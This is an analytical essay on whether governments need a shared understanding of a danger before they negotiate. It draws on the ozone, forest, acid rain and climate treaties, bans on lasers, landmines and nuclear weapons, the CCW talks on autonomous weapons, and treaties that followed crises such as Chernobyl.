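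In estimates published in 1988, the EPA put the protocol's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the agency expected American cuts to bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion. The models behind these estimates may have been badly wrong, but the cuts would still have been worthwhile if the benefits had been overstated by a factor of 50. Dietz's comparison of environmental negotiations and the threshold model described earlier both suggest that governments can tolerate more uncertainty when acting is cheap, and this case is a clear example.

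The delegates shared some understanding. In the spring of 1987, scientists met to compare what their models predicted under different limits on CFCs, and all the models predicted that ozone would decline if production kept growing. The governments therefore had a plausible mechanism and a common way to compare limits. That may satisfy the claim that understanding must come first, if governments need only enough agreement to choose between policies. But it was much less than the agreement on causes that Cooper thought governments needed before they could deal with cholera.

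Governments knew too little about the risk when they negotiated the ozone treaty, so they designed it to be changed later. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) calls this approach "start-and-strengthen". Independent panels advise the member countries on science, technology and economics. The members can then tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without every parliament having to ratify again. In Montreal, a government that doubted the science could accept a modest cut, knowing that the cuts would deepen if the evidence showed greater harm.

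Later evidence showed a more serious problem. In March 1989 the twelve countries of the European Community agreed to give up CFCs by the end of the century, and in June 1990, 93 countries agreed in London to phase them out. Governments brought the date forward at later meetings. The ozone treaties were therefore both early and effective, although governments agreed to the strongest limits after scientists had explained the Antarctic ozone hole. If governments had waited for that explanation before negotiating, they would have started in 1988 with no treaty to strengthen.

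### Why forests got no treaty

In a 2003 article, the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov suggested how governments could sign in Montreal while so much was uncertain. He thought scholars were arguing past each other because they treated "knowledge" as one thing. A government may know how extensive a problem is, what causes it, or what harm it does across borders, and may know one without the others. To find out which kind of knowledge mattered, he compared ozone with forests, where governments tried to negotiate a treaty and failed.

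The leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies called for a forest convention in 1990. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that forests were a national resource and that rich countries had cut down most of their own. At the Rio de Janeiro summit in 1992, governments adopted only a set of "non-legally binding" principles. They discussed a treaty again in two rounds of UN talks between 1995 and 2000, but set up a permanent forum for discussion instead.

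Lack of information about deforestation did not cause this failure. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that the tropics had lost about 15 million hectares of forest a year during the 1980s, an area larger than England. The figures had errors, but nobody seriously doubted that forests were shrinking quickly. Researchers had also studied the causes at length, including farming, logging and road building. They knew much less about how forest loss in one country harmed people in another. Many of the best-documented effects, such as soil erosion and the loss of firewood, mainly harmed the country where the trees were cut.

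| Kind of knowledge | Ozone in 1987 | Forests in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the problem | No confirmed loss outside Antarctica | Fairly good estimates |
| Causes | A plausible theory, still in dispute | Well studied |
| Harm across borders | Widely accepted: more ultraviolet light, and with it more skin cancer | Poorly documented |
| Result | Binding cuts | No treaty |

Dimitrov concluded that knowledge of harm across borders matters most, because governments use it to work out their interests. Suppose a country learns that its neighbour is losing a tenth of its forest every decade to cattle ranching. It still doesn't know whether its own citizens will suffer, so it has no clear reason to pay the neighbour to stop or to limit its own ranchers in exchange. CFCs, by contrast, mix throughout the atmosphere, so every government could see that other countries' spray cans might give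 its own citizens cancer.

He also considered whether power could explain the difference. The United States was, at least at first, the most powerful supporter of a treaty in both cases, but it succeeded only on ozone. By 1997 it opposed a forest convention, while Malaysia, which had led the resistance at Rio, supported one. American support was not enough to produce a treaty, but it could still have been necessary, since the ozone talks had strong American support until the end and the forest talks did not.

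Dimitrov himself warned that the two cases differ in many other ways. A few companies made CFCs, but millions of farmers and loggers clear forests, and several governments depend on the income. A forest treaty would also have governed how countries use their own land. The outcomes fit the explanation that knowledge of cross-border harm was decisive, but two cases with so many differences cannot prove it.

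He probably also understates how much governments need to know about causes. The fact that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer is a reason to ban CFCs only if there is some reason to think that CFCs let more of it reach the ground. In 1987 governments lacked proof of this, but they had a theory good enough to act on. The ozone case therefore shows only that governments can negotiate when knowledge of causes is disputed, not when they have none.

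The forest case is further complicated because governments themselves had decided what counted as a forest problem. Deforestation seriously affects other countries by releasing carbon dioxide and destroying species. But governments were negotiating separate conventions on climate and biodiversity at the same time, and opened both for signature at Rio. Much of what was left for a forest treaty to address had effects only within national borders. Governments later agreed on rules under the climate convention for rewarding countries that keep carbon in their forests, which suggests that Dimitrov was right about what makes them willing to agree.

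The publisher's summary of Dimitrov's later book, *Science and International Policy* (2006), criticises earlier scholarship for concentrating on treaties that governments signed. The book adds a success, on air pollution, and a failure, on coral reefs, which brings the total to four cases, still very few, of which two are failures.

### Signing first and measuring afterwards

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur, which turns into acid in the air and falls with rain and snow, sometimes more than a thousand kilometres away. In the late 1960s the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén argued that foreign pollution was acidifying Scandinavian lakes and killing their fish. Britain and West Germany, two of the largest emitters in Western Europe, doubted that harmful amounts of their sulphur travelled that far. A joint research programme among Western countries from 1972 to 1977 confirmed that large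 amounts of sulphur crossed borders. But its estimates for individual countries were rough, and how much damage the sulphur did remained in dispute.

Governments still signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in November 1979, partly because of East-West diplomacy. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had proposed European cooperation on the environment as a way to improve relations between East and West, and air pollution was a subject both sides could discuss. The signatories promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and, as far as possible, gradually reduce it. The convention contained no figures or deadlines, so even governments that rejected the Scandinavian case could sign it.

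The acid rain treaty did give governments a shared measuring system. Stations across Europe recorded sulphur in air and rain. Modellers combined these records with weather data and each country's emissions to calculate how much of one country's sulphur landed in another. Officials called the resulting tables "blame matrices". The members agreed in 1984 to fund the system jointly, and it served both sides of the Cold War. Governments therefore built much of their shared understanding after signing, through a programme they controlled. This counts against the idea that independent bodies must build it beforehand.

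Binding limits followed in 1985, when 21 governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions or the amount crossing their borders by 30 per cent by 1993. They chose a round number that they could all understand, which was not based on where the sulphur fell or how much harm it did. West Germany had changed sides in 1982, after German scientists reported that air pollution was killing the country's own forests. Britain refused to sign. The prevailing winds carried much of its sulphur out to sea or to other countries, so better measurements mostly confirmed that others would receive many of the benefits of a British cut. This fits Oran Young's theory of the veil of uncertainty, which predicts that governments find it harder to agree as they learn who would gain and who would lose.

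A second sulphur treaty, in 1994, depended much more on science. The assessments that Clark and colleagues studied include work for the convention by a research institute near Vienna, where scientists from East and West had built a computer model of acid rain. Governments used the model to compare the cheapest ways of bringing pollution closer to the level that lakes and soils could tolerate, and then accepted different limits for different countries. Britain signed this time and promised to cut its sulphur emissions by 80 per cent between 1980 and 2010.

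European sulphur emissions have fallen enormously, but it is less certain that the convention caused the fall. Britain was switching its power stations from coal to gas, the European Community had passed its own pollution law, and many factories in Eastern Europe closed after 1989. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) found that countries which ratified the 1985 protocol cut emissions more than others, but would probably have done so without it. The case is good evidence that governments can build a shared understanding inside a treaty, but weaker evidence that this understanding made them cut pollution.

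In a review of the field in *Environment*, Haas counts more than 140 multilateral environmental treaties signed since 1920. Framework treaties made up 3 per cent of those signed before 1973 and 19 per cent of those signed afterwards. He also describes a case in which ignorance made it easier to begin. When Mediterranean governments became alarmed about the state of their sea in the early 1970s, officials did not know which pollutants their countries were releasing or what harm these did, and they turned to scientists for advice. Politicians also did not know how strongly industry would object, so they took risks that Haas thinks they would otherwise have avoided. He credits the plan they adopted with reversing much of the sea's decline.

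### Climate change and the limits of agreement

Shared understanding has not been enough to produce an effective treaty on climate change. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and two years later governments adopted the UN climate convention, agreeing to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The panel could not yet say with confidence that humans had already warmed the planet. In its second report it found a "discernible human influence", and by 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly two-thirds higher than in 1990.

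Governments' promises on climate did not become much stronger as the science did. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, almost every country submits a plan to limit its emissions, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

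One reason is cost, since energy, transport, farming and building all produce greenhouse gases, whereas CFCs came from a small branch of the chemical industry. Another, as in the threshold model, is that each country pays for all of its own cuts but gets only part of the benefit, so its ministers can accept everything in the IPCC's reports and still prefer to let other countries act. With CFCs, the EPA expected the United States to gain more than 60 times what it spent even if it acted alone. Haas adds that, within countries, the industries that pay for pollution control are usually better organised than the people who benefit from it.

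Governments also disagree about who should pay. *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the United States has produced nearly a quarter of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1850. China now emits more each year, but less per person. Each of these measures would divide the cost differently, and no climate model can determine which division is fair. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that set limits for developed countries but none for developing ones. It had consented unanimously to the 1992 convention, when the science was less certain but the treaty required much less.

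Grundmann calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem because it had one main remedy and a clear measure of success. He considers climate change a "wicked" problem, which people can manage but not solve permanently because they disagree about what success would mean. He also points out that scientists did not agree on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. The IPCC's likely range in 2013 was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and he reasoned that the problem could look minor or catastrophic depending on the value chosen.

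The panel has since narrowed that range to 2.5–4°C, yet governments' pledges still fall short of their own goals, so uncertainty on this point was probably not the main obstacle. Grundmann also exaggerates the contrast when he writes that developing countries played no role in the ozone treaty. They won a ten-year delay in Montreal, and China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed in 1990 to pay into a fund to help them give up CFCs. The ozone talks also raised a dispute about fairness, but the cost was low enough for governments to settle it with payments.

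The thesis *International regime formation* examines why governments had built an international regime for ozone by the end of 1991 but not for global warming. It proposes that such a regime needs all three of scientific consensus, costs that each country can tolerate, and terms that seem fair worldwide. Climate change fits this proposal well, because the condition of scientific consensus has been met far better than the other two. The Montreal Protocol on ozone fits only if "consensus" can include a theory that scientists were still testing.

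Shared understanding can also decline after governments have signed. In January 2026 the United States began to withdraw from the climate convention and announced it was leaving the IPCC. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called these and other international bodies wasteful and, in some cases, a threat to American sovereignty, according to the Associated Press. The country's second departure from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January (Anews, *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect*, 2026), and its exit from the convention is due in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026).

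The United States may have left because its government no longer shared an understanding of the risk, which could support the view that understanding must come first. President Trump had told the UN General Assembly the previous September that climate change was a "con job", although American scientists had not changed their minds and the evidence was far stronger than when President George H. W. Bush signed the convention in 1992. But if an election can remove a government's shared understanding, achieving it once, before the talks, doesn't secure a treaty for long.

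At a meeting in Ethiopia in October 2026, the governments that remain in the IPCC failed for the sixth time to agree on when the panel should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Much of the earlier argument had been over whether the reports should be ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. A government that expects a report to increase pressure on it has a reason to want it published later, so governments are now bargaining over the timing of the assessment that was supposed to inform their negotiations.

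The climate treaties have done some good. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected policies at the time to lead to warming of well over 3°C by 2100. By 2025 its estimate had fallen to about 2.8°C. Cheaper solar and wind power explain part of the improvement, though government targets and subsidies helped to make them cheaper. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) reports that the programme's forecast worsened again in October 2026. Even if every country keeps its promises, the programme expects a further 1.2°C of warming above current temperatures, about 0.1°C more than it did a year earlier, partly because of the American withdrawal. Such limited progress after more than 30 years of well-organised assessments counts against the idea that a treaty will follow once governments understand a danger.

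### What comparisons of many treaties find

Scholars have also compared larger numbers of environmental treaties. Haas, Mitchell and Gonçalves, in *Advanced scholarship*, conclude from several of these studies that treaties with organised scientific involvement produce broader commitments and better environmental results than treaties without it. One study they cite, by Steinar Andresen and colleagues (2000), examined five cases, including whaling, acid rain, ozone and climate. Edward Miles and colleagues (2002) covered 14 international regimes, meaning treaties together with the bodies and rules that grow up around them, and divided them into 37 cases. They found that regimes tended to work better when governments understood the problem well, and less well when governments' interests conflicted.

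Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn (2006) built a database of 23 environmental regimes and asked experts on each to code how it had developed. They found that understanding of the problem usually improved during the life of a regime, and that the regime's own research and monitoring often contributed, as happened with acid rain.

These comparisons support the modest claim that better understanding leads to better treaties. They can't show that understanding is necessary before talks begin, because the researchers mostly studied regimes that already existed, which leaves out failures such as the forest talks. Five, 14 or 23 cases are also too few to separate the effect of knowledge from that of cost, especially if governments pay for more research on problems they already intend to solve.

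In these studies, "organised scientific involvement" usually means committees, monitoring networks and regular assessments, many of which governments created under the treaties themselves. A government that took the finding as a reason to postpone negotiations until scientists agreed would also delay some of the institutions that, according to the same research, help treaties succeed.

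## What can expert bodies and campaigners achieve when governments disagree about a danger?

The scientific bodies behind the environmental treaties mostly worked for governments that had asked for their help. Outsiders have often tried to build a shared understanding of a weapon while some governments were determined to keep it. These outsiders include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions in protecting victims of war, and several coalitions of campaigners. They have worked on blinding lasers, landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

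All but the nuclear talks began under the same treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and they can add a protocol for each new kind of weapon. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 members can block one.

| Weapon | Who built the common view | Who shared it | Who joined a treaty | What changed |
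|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | The ICRC, with eye doctors and laser specialists | Nearly all governments by 1995 | About 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China | No confirmed large-scale use |
| Landmines | ICRC surgeons and campaigners | Most governments, but some thought their armies needed mines | 161 states as of February 2026, without those three powers | Members destroyed over 55 million mines; casualties fell, then rose |
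| Nuclear weapons | The ICRC, campaigners and governments without the weapons | Nearly everyone on the effects, far fewer on the need for a ban | More than 70 states, none with nuclear weapons | No known cut in any arsenal |
| Autonomous weapons | Government delegates, with the ICRC and campaigners | All CCW members on some elements of a text | No treaty yet | Governments extended the talks to 2028 |

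### A ban on lasers that few armies wanted

By the 1980s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers knew that a portable laser could burn a soldier's retina from far away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The ICRC then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 for laser engineers, eye doctors, military officers and lawyers. The doctors explained that surgery could not repair the damage. Louise Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer, wrote that the participants disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding weapons, but that most wanted a new rule. This was an incompletely theorized agreement, like the one behind the ABM Treaty.

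In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Vienna and adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage cameras and gunsights, even if such a laser accidentally blinds somebody.

The weapons' low military value explains much of this success. An army could usually shoot a soldier it could see, and the ban did not cover the lasers that armies used most. Commanders also had reason to fear a cheap weapon that could blind the pilot of an expensive aircraft. Still, some governments had been interested in such weapons. A Chinese company was advertising a portable blinding laser in 1995, and the US Army planned to buy a rifle-mounted laser that attacked gunsights but could also blind people. The American government had resisted a ban but changed its position that September,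 four months after Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes. The campaigners probably had some influence on this decision, though the government gave up little by making it.

Landmines were on the agenda of the same Vienna conference. Delegates knew far more about mines, which had injured people for decades, than about blinding lasers, whose harm was mostly a forecast. Yet they banned the lasers and adjourned without agreeing on mines. This rough comparison suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to agreement on mines, which many of their armies owned and considered useful.

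### Landmines and the move to another forum

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, and can stay dangerous for decades after a war. In 1991 two ICRC surgeons, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, published a study of 757 mine patients from two hospitals. They found that people who had stepped on a buried mine always needed an amputation, and that these patients used the most blood and surgeons' time. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Campaigners argued that a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, and that this mattered more than its military usefulness.

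The ICRC also questioned how useful mines were. A study it commissioned, published in 1996, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found little evidence that mines had decided any of them. Dozens of military officers endorsed the findings, which made it harder for defence ministries to dismiss the campaign as naive.

In May 1996, CCW members agreed on new rules that restricted mines but did not ban them. Mines had to be detectable, and those outside fenced and guarded areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves after a time. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Supporters wrote the treaty outside the CCW, and at the final talks in Oslo they could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the main rules applied. The other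 delegates refused, and 122 governments signed in December without the United States, Russia or China.

The treaty's members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly report by campaigners, recorded over 9,000 casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty does not account for the whole decline, since several wars had ended by then and donors had paid for mine clearance. By 2024 casualties had risen to 6,279, about 90 per cent of them civilians. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had the most. The later casualties don't show that the treaty failed among its members, since many were in countries outside it or were caused by devices that armed groups had made.

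Some countries outside the mine ban treaty changed their behaviour too. The United States has produced no anti-personnel mines since 1997 and has hardly used any since 1991, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, however, has laid them in Ukraine on an enormous scale since 2022.

That war also led several members to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments said that they might need mines to stop a Russian invasion and that Russia had never accepted the same limits. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension and does not let a country at war withdraw until the fighting ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained a member.

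The governments that left the treaty did so because they had come to expect more from mines as a defence. None claimed that mines were less dangerous to civilians than they had thought, and they still mostly accepted the humanitarian case for the treaty. A shared understanding of the harm had helped to bring them in, but it did not keep them in once their view of the military threat changed.

### A nuclear ban without nuclear powers

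Governments that wanted to ban nuclear weapons copied the landmine campaign. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and 158 states attended the last one. The International Committee of the Red Cross told delegates that no government or aid agency could adequately help the survivors. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition that began in 2007, pressed for a treaty even if nuclear-armed states refused to take part.

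In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the UN, and only the Netherlands voted against. The treaty bans making, owning, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

The nuclear powers did not reject the medical evidence. In 2010 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had joined other governments in expressing concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. But they concluded that they should keep nuclear weapons to deter their enemies from using them, while supporters of the ban concluded that nobody should have them. As in 1946, the two sides knew roughly the same facts but differed on the remedy, so more expert meetings on burns and radiation would probably not have ended the disagreement.

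Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. That could take decades, so nobody can rule it out yet. Critics answer that the pressure falls mainly on democracies, where campaigners can organise freely, and much less on Russia, China or North Korea.

### Twelve years of talks about autonomous weapons

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal "group of governmental experts" replaced these meetings in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists mostly of diplomats and officials who speak for their governments.

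Governments have disagreed about how to define autonomous weapons since they began discussing them. The US Defense Department defines one as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. That covers guns that some warships have used since the 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, which covers a weapon only if it also cannot be stopped, strikes indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would restrict almost nothing.

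ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022) defines these weapons much as the United States does, although the ICRC wants to ban some of them and restrict the rest. It explains that sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that fits a general description of a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates the weapon may therefore not know exactly whom it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, which is harder when they don't know what the weapon will attack.

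At the CCW's review conference in 2021, the United States, Japan and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). The following July, the expert group began its final meeting of the year with draft conclusions that some autonomous weapons must never be used and that others need limits. But the final conclusions left out the specific problems these weapons pose and gave no direction on how to deal with them, as ICRC recorded.

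In 2023, governments told the CCW Group of Governmental Experts to write "elements" of a possible instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the elements as reflecting "areas of convergence" among the members. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Support for negotiating had also grown. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the draft text in September 2025. By the end of a week of talks in March 2026 there were more than 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

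That shared text did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Before the review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed. Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed to give the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

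The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. The decision was worded vaguely enough that ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) described it as an agreement to open formal negotiations. Diplomats told Reuters that they had spent hours overnight arguing over a handful of words, which helps explain the vagueness.

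### When discussion serves as delay

A government that doesn't want a treaty can always say that the others have not yet agreed on what they are regulating. If the forum works by consensus and everyone accepts that shared understanding must come first, that government can block a treaty by continuing to disagree, without defending the weapon or voting against a ban.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) argues that some governments wanted a long mandate for expert talks on autonomous weapons so that the issue would stay out of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. After the 2026 conference, the physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

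Motives are hard to prove, but some of the obstruction clearly had nothing to do with understanding the weapons. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia would accept the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so delegates had to meet informally. The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. In November 2026, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. ABC Color reports that the United States, Russia and Israel resisted mainly because they did not want a binding instrument, a position they could hold under any definition of an autonomous weapon.

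Opponents of a new treaty have substantive arguments. The United States has long maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that precise targeting could spare civilians. A government that believes this might sincerely want to learn more about how the weapons perform before it accepts a ban. The talks have also achieved more than a pure delaying tactic would have allowed. They produced a common text for more than 70 states to build on, and brought the governments most opposed to a treaty into a consensus on parts of it.

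One way to tell a sincere request from a delaying tactic is to ask what would satisfy it. A government that needs a definition can propose one and say what it would sign if others accepted it. If it raises a new condition each time the others meet the last one, it is probably stalling. By that test, the record since 2022 looks more like delay, although governments did not all behave alike. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye, for example, said it would join the September 2026 consensus on a "clear understanding" about the elements, so it was at least willing to record its reservation and let the report through.

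Earlier negotiators did not need agreed definitions before they began. The 1996 mine rules applied to mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near, so governments could dispute whether they covered mines with more than one purpose. Delegates in Oslo dropped the word "primarily" a year later. In Vienna, governments agreed on a medical test for permanent blindness and wrote it into the laser protocol. The nuclear ban does not define a nuclear weapon. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, without first agreeing on a definition of AI.

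### A strong text or the strongest states

When campaigners cannot persuade the main military powers to accept a strong treaty, they have to choose between pursuing it without those powers and seeking a weaker one that includes them. Suppose the world's countries own 1,000 weapons. If the countries willing to accept a ban own 300 of them, the ban removes 300, while a treaty that makes every country give up a tenth removes 100. If the willing countries own 20, the ban removes 20 and the weaker treaty still removes 100. The ban could still do more good in the long run if it shamed enough other countries into giving up their weapons.

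For landmines, the strong treaty was probably the better choice. Its members owned tens of millions of mines, and the United States largely stopped using mines even though it did not sign. The weaker CCW rules of 1996 bind the United States, Russia and China, but they let all three keep their mines and did not prevent Russia from laying huge numbers in Ukraine. The countries willing to ban nuclear weapons owned none, so that ban depends entirely on changing the behaviour of countries that reject it.

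Autonomous weapons fall somewhere in between. Some of the governments that oppose binding rules are leading developers, so a treaty without them would not cover many of the most advanced weapons. But most countries have yet to buy such weapons in large numbers. A ban among 100 of them could keep the weapons out of many armies and deprive manufacturers of customers, which would be harder if everyone already owned them.

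Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than it is for mines. Officials can count mines and watch them being destroyed, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a person steers, and a software update could turn one into the other. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021), who compared campaigns against several weapons, warn that autonomy is a function that many kinds of weapon can have, so the methods that worked against mines may not work as well against autonomous weapons. They recommend that campaigners focus on requiring human control and on the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill.

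Governments can negotiate in one forum and later turn to another. Many of them accepted the weak mine rules in 1996 and signed the complete ban the next year, and they could do the same with autonomous weapons. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials already want states to consider a process outside the CCW. But the older forum may achieve little after the most determined states have moved their efforts elsewhere. As late as 2021, the ICRC regretted that CCW members had again been unable to agree on action against mines other than anti-personnel ones, such as anti-vehicle mines.

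The case for staying in the CCW depends on whether the main military powers would accept limits that change what they do. A protocol requiring human control over attacks on people could justify several years of negotiation if Russia and the United States signed and obeyed it. If the main powers will accept only a restatement of existing law, governments that leave to write a stronger treaty lose very little. The expert group must recommend by 2028 whether its instrument should be binding. If the same governments still refuse then, they will be objecting to the limits themselves, and further study of the weapons is unlikely to change that.

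## Does agreement need a shared catastrophe?

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them on a large scale, but they have rarely acted that early. Some people who follow AI diplomacy doubt that experts can persuade governments to accept real limits before something terrible happens. If the doubters are right, shared understanding won't be enough to start serious negotiations.

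In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for this view. They argue that lasting international rules have rarely come from foresight alone, and that governments more often write them after a system has failed. They see almost no chance of binding rules on AI under present conditions, because the United States has most of the leading companies and no reason to restrain them through a treaty, China won't let outsiders examine its companies' models and training methods, and smaller powers fear losing access to the technology. They think a bad enough crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation, and by letting leaders override whoever normally blocks a decision. They urge governments to prepare for such a crisis, though they don't welcome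 one.

### Three crises and what came of them

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is cited as a case where a shared catastrophe led to agreement. All the large economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, and officials understood fairly well how losses spread from one bank to the next. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act quickly. Governments then made the G20 their main forum for economic policy, set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for financial risks, and agreed on Basel III, which requires banks to hold more capital against losses. Most of this built on existing institutions and rules. The Board replaced the weaker Financial Stability Forum, and Basel III was the third set of rules in a series. Poorer countries had little say in any of it, though the crisis had hurt them too.

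WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. In Britain it forced hospitals to cancel operations, and the government later strengthened its system for handling cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping clarify which cyberattacks governments consider unacceptable. But they concede that it led to very little international governance, and they trace the UN norms on the subject to 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry is therefore weak evidence that crises produce international rules.

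The paper cites COVID-19 as a warning. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million, yet governments mostly acted separately. The paper attributes this to weak institutions, distrust of experts, and disputes over where the virus came from and who was at fault. It concludes that governing in a crisis "depends critically on fundamental shared understanding". That is close to the claim that understanding must come before negotiation, because if governments can use a catastrophe only when they agree on what happened, a catastrophe can't replace shared understanding.

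Wilkinson and colleagues infer from these cases that the outcome of a crisis depends largely on existing institutions and expertise. They think lasting rules are most likely when the problem is obvious, hurts all the major powers about equally, and falls in a field with trusted experts and working international bodies. They therefore advise governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties now and adopt them when a crisis comes.

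The advice is sensible, but the three cases can't show that governments need a crisis, because they were chosen for being crises. Another of the paper's examples suggests that governments don't need one. American officials had drafted limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, years before governments adopted such limits in Kigali in 2016. The draft was useful, but governments adopted the limits without an HFC disaster.

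### What was ready before Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government waited nearly three days to disclose the accident. On 21 May, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have two conventions drafted, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Watanabe records in *Multilateral conventions* that experts from 62 countries produced both drafts within five weeks, by the middle of August. Governments adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

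The experts could work that fast because they already had much of the content. The agency had circulated model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, its experts wrote two sets of guidelines. The agency issued the first, on assistance, in 1984 and the second, on which accidents governments should report, in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the Soviet Union had helped write the reporting guidelines, which served as the basis for the new convention. The IAEA's published record of the drafting includes both sets of guidelines alongside the working drafts.

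Experts had written most of the rule into the guidelines before the Chernobyl explosion, but governments accepted an obligation only afterward. Earlier efforts to turn the guidelines into binding conventions had failed. The Soviet government was slow to report the accident, even though its own experts had helped write the guidelines. The head of the Soviet delegation said that officials had not grasped how large the accident was. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the agency's director, what difference the convention would have made, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

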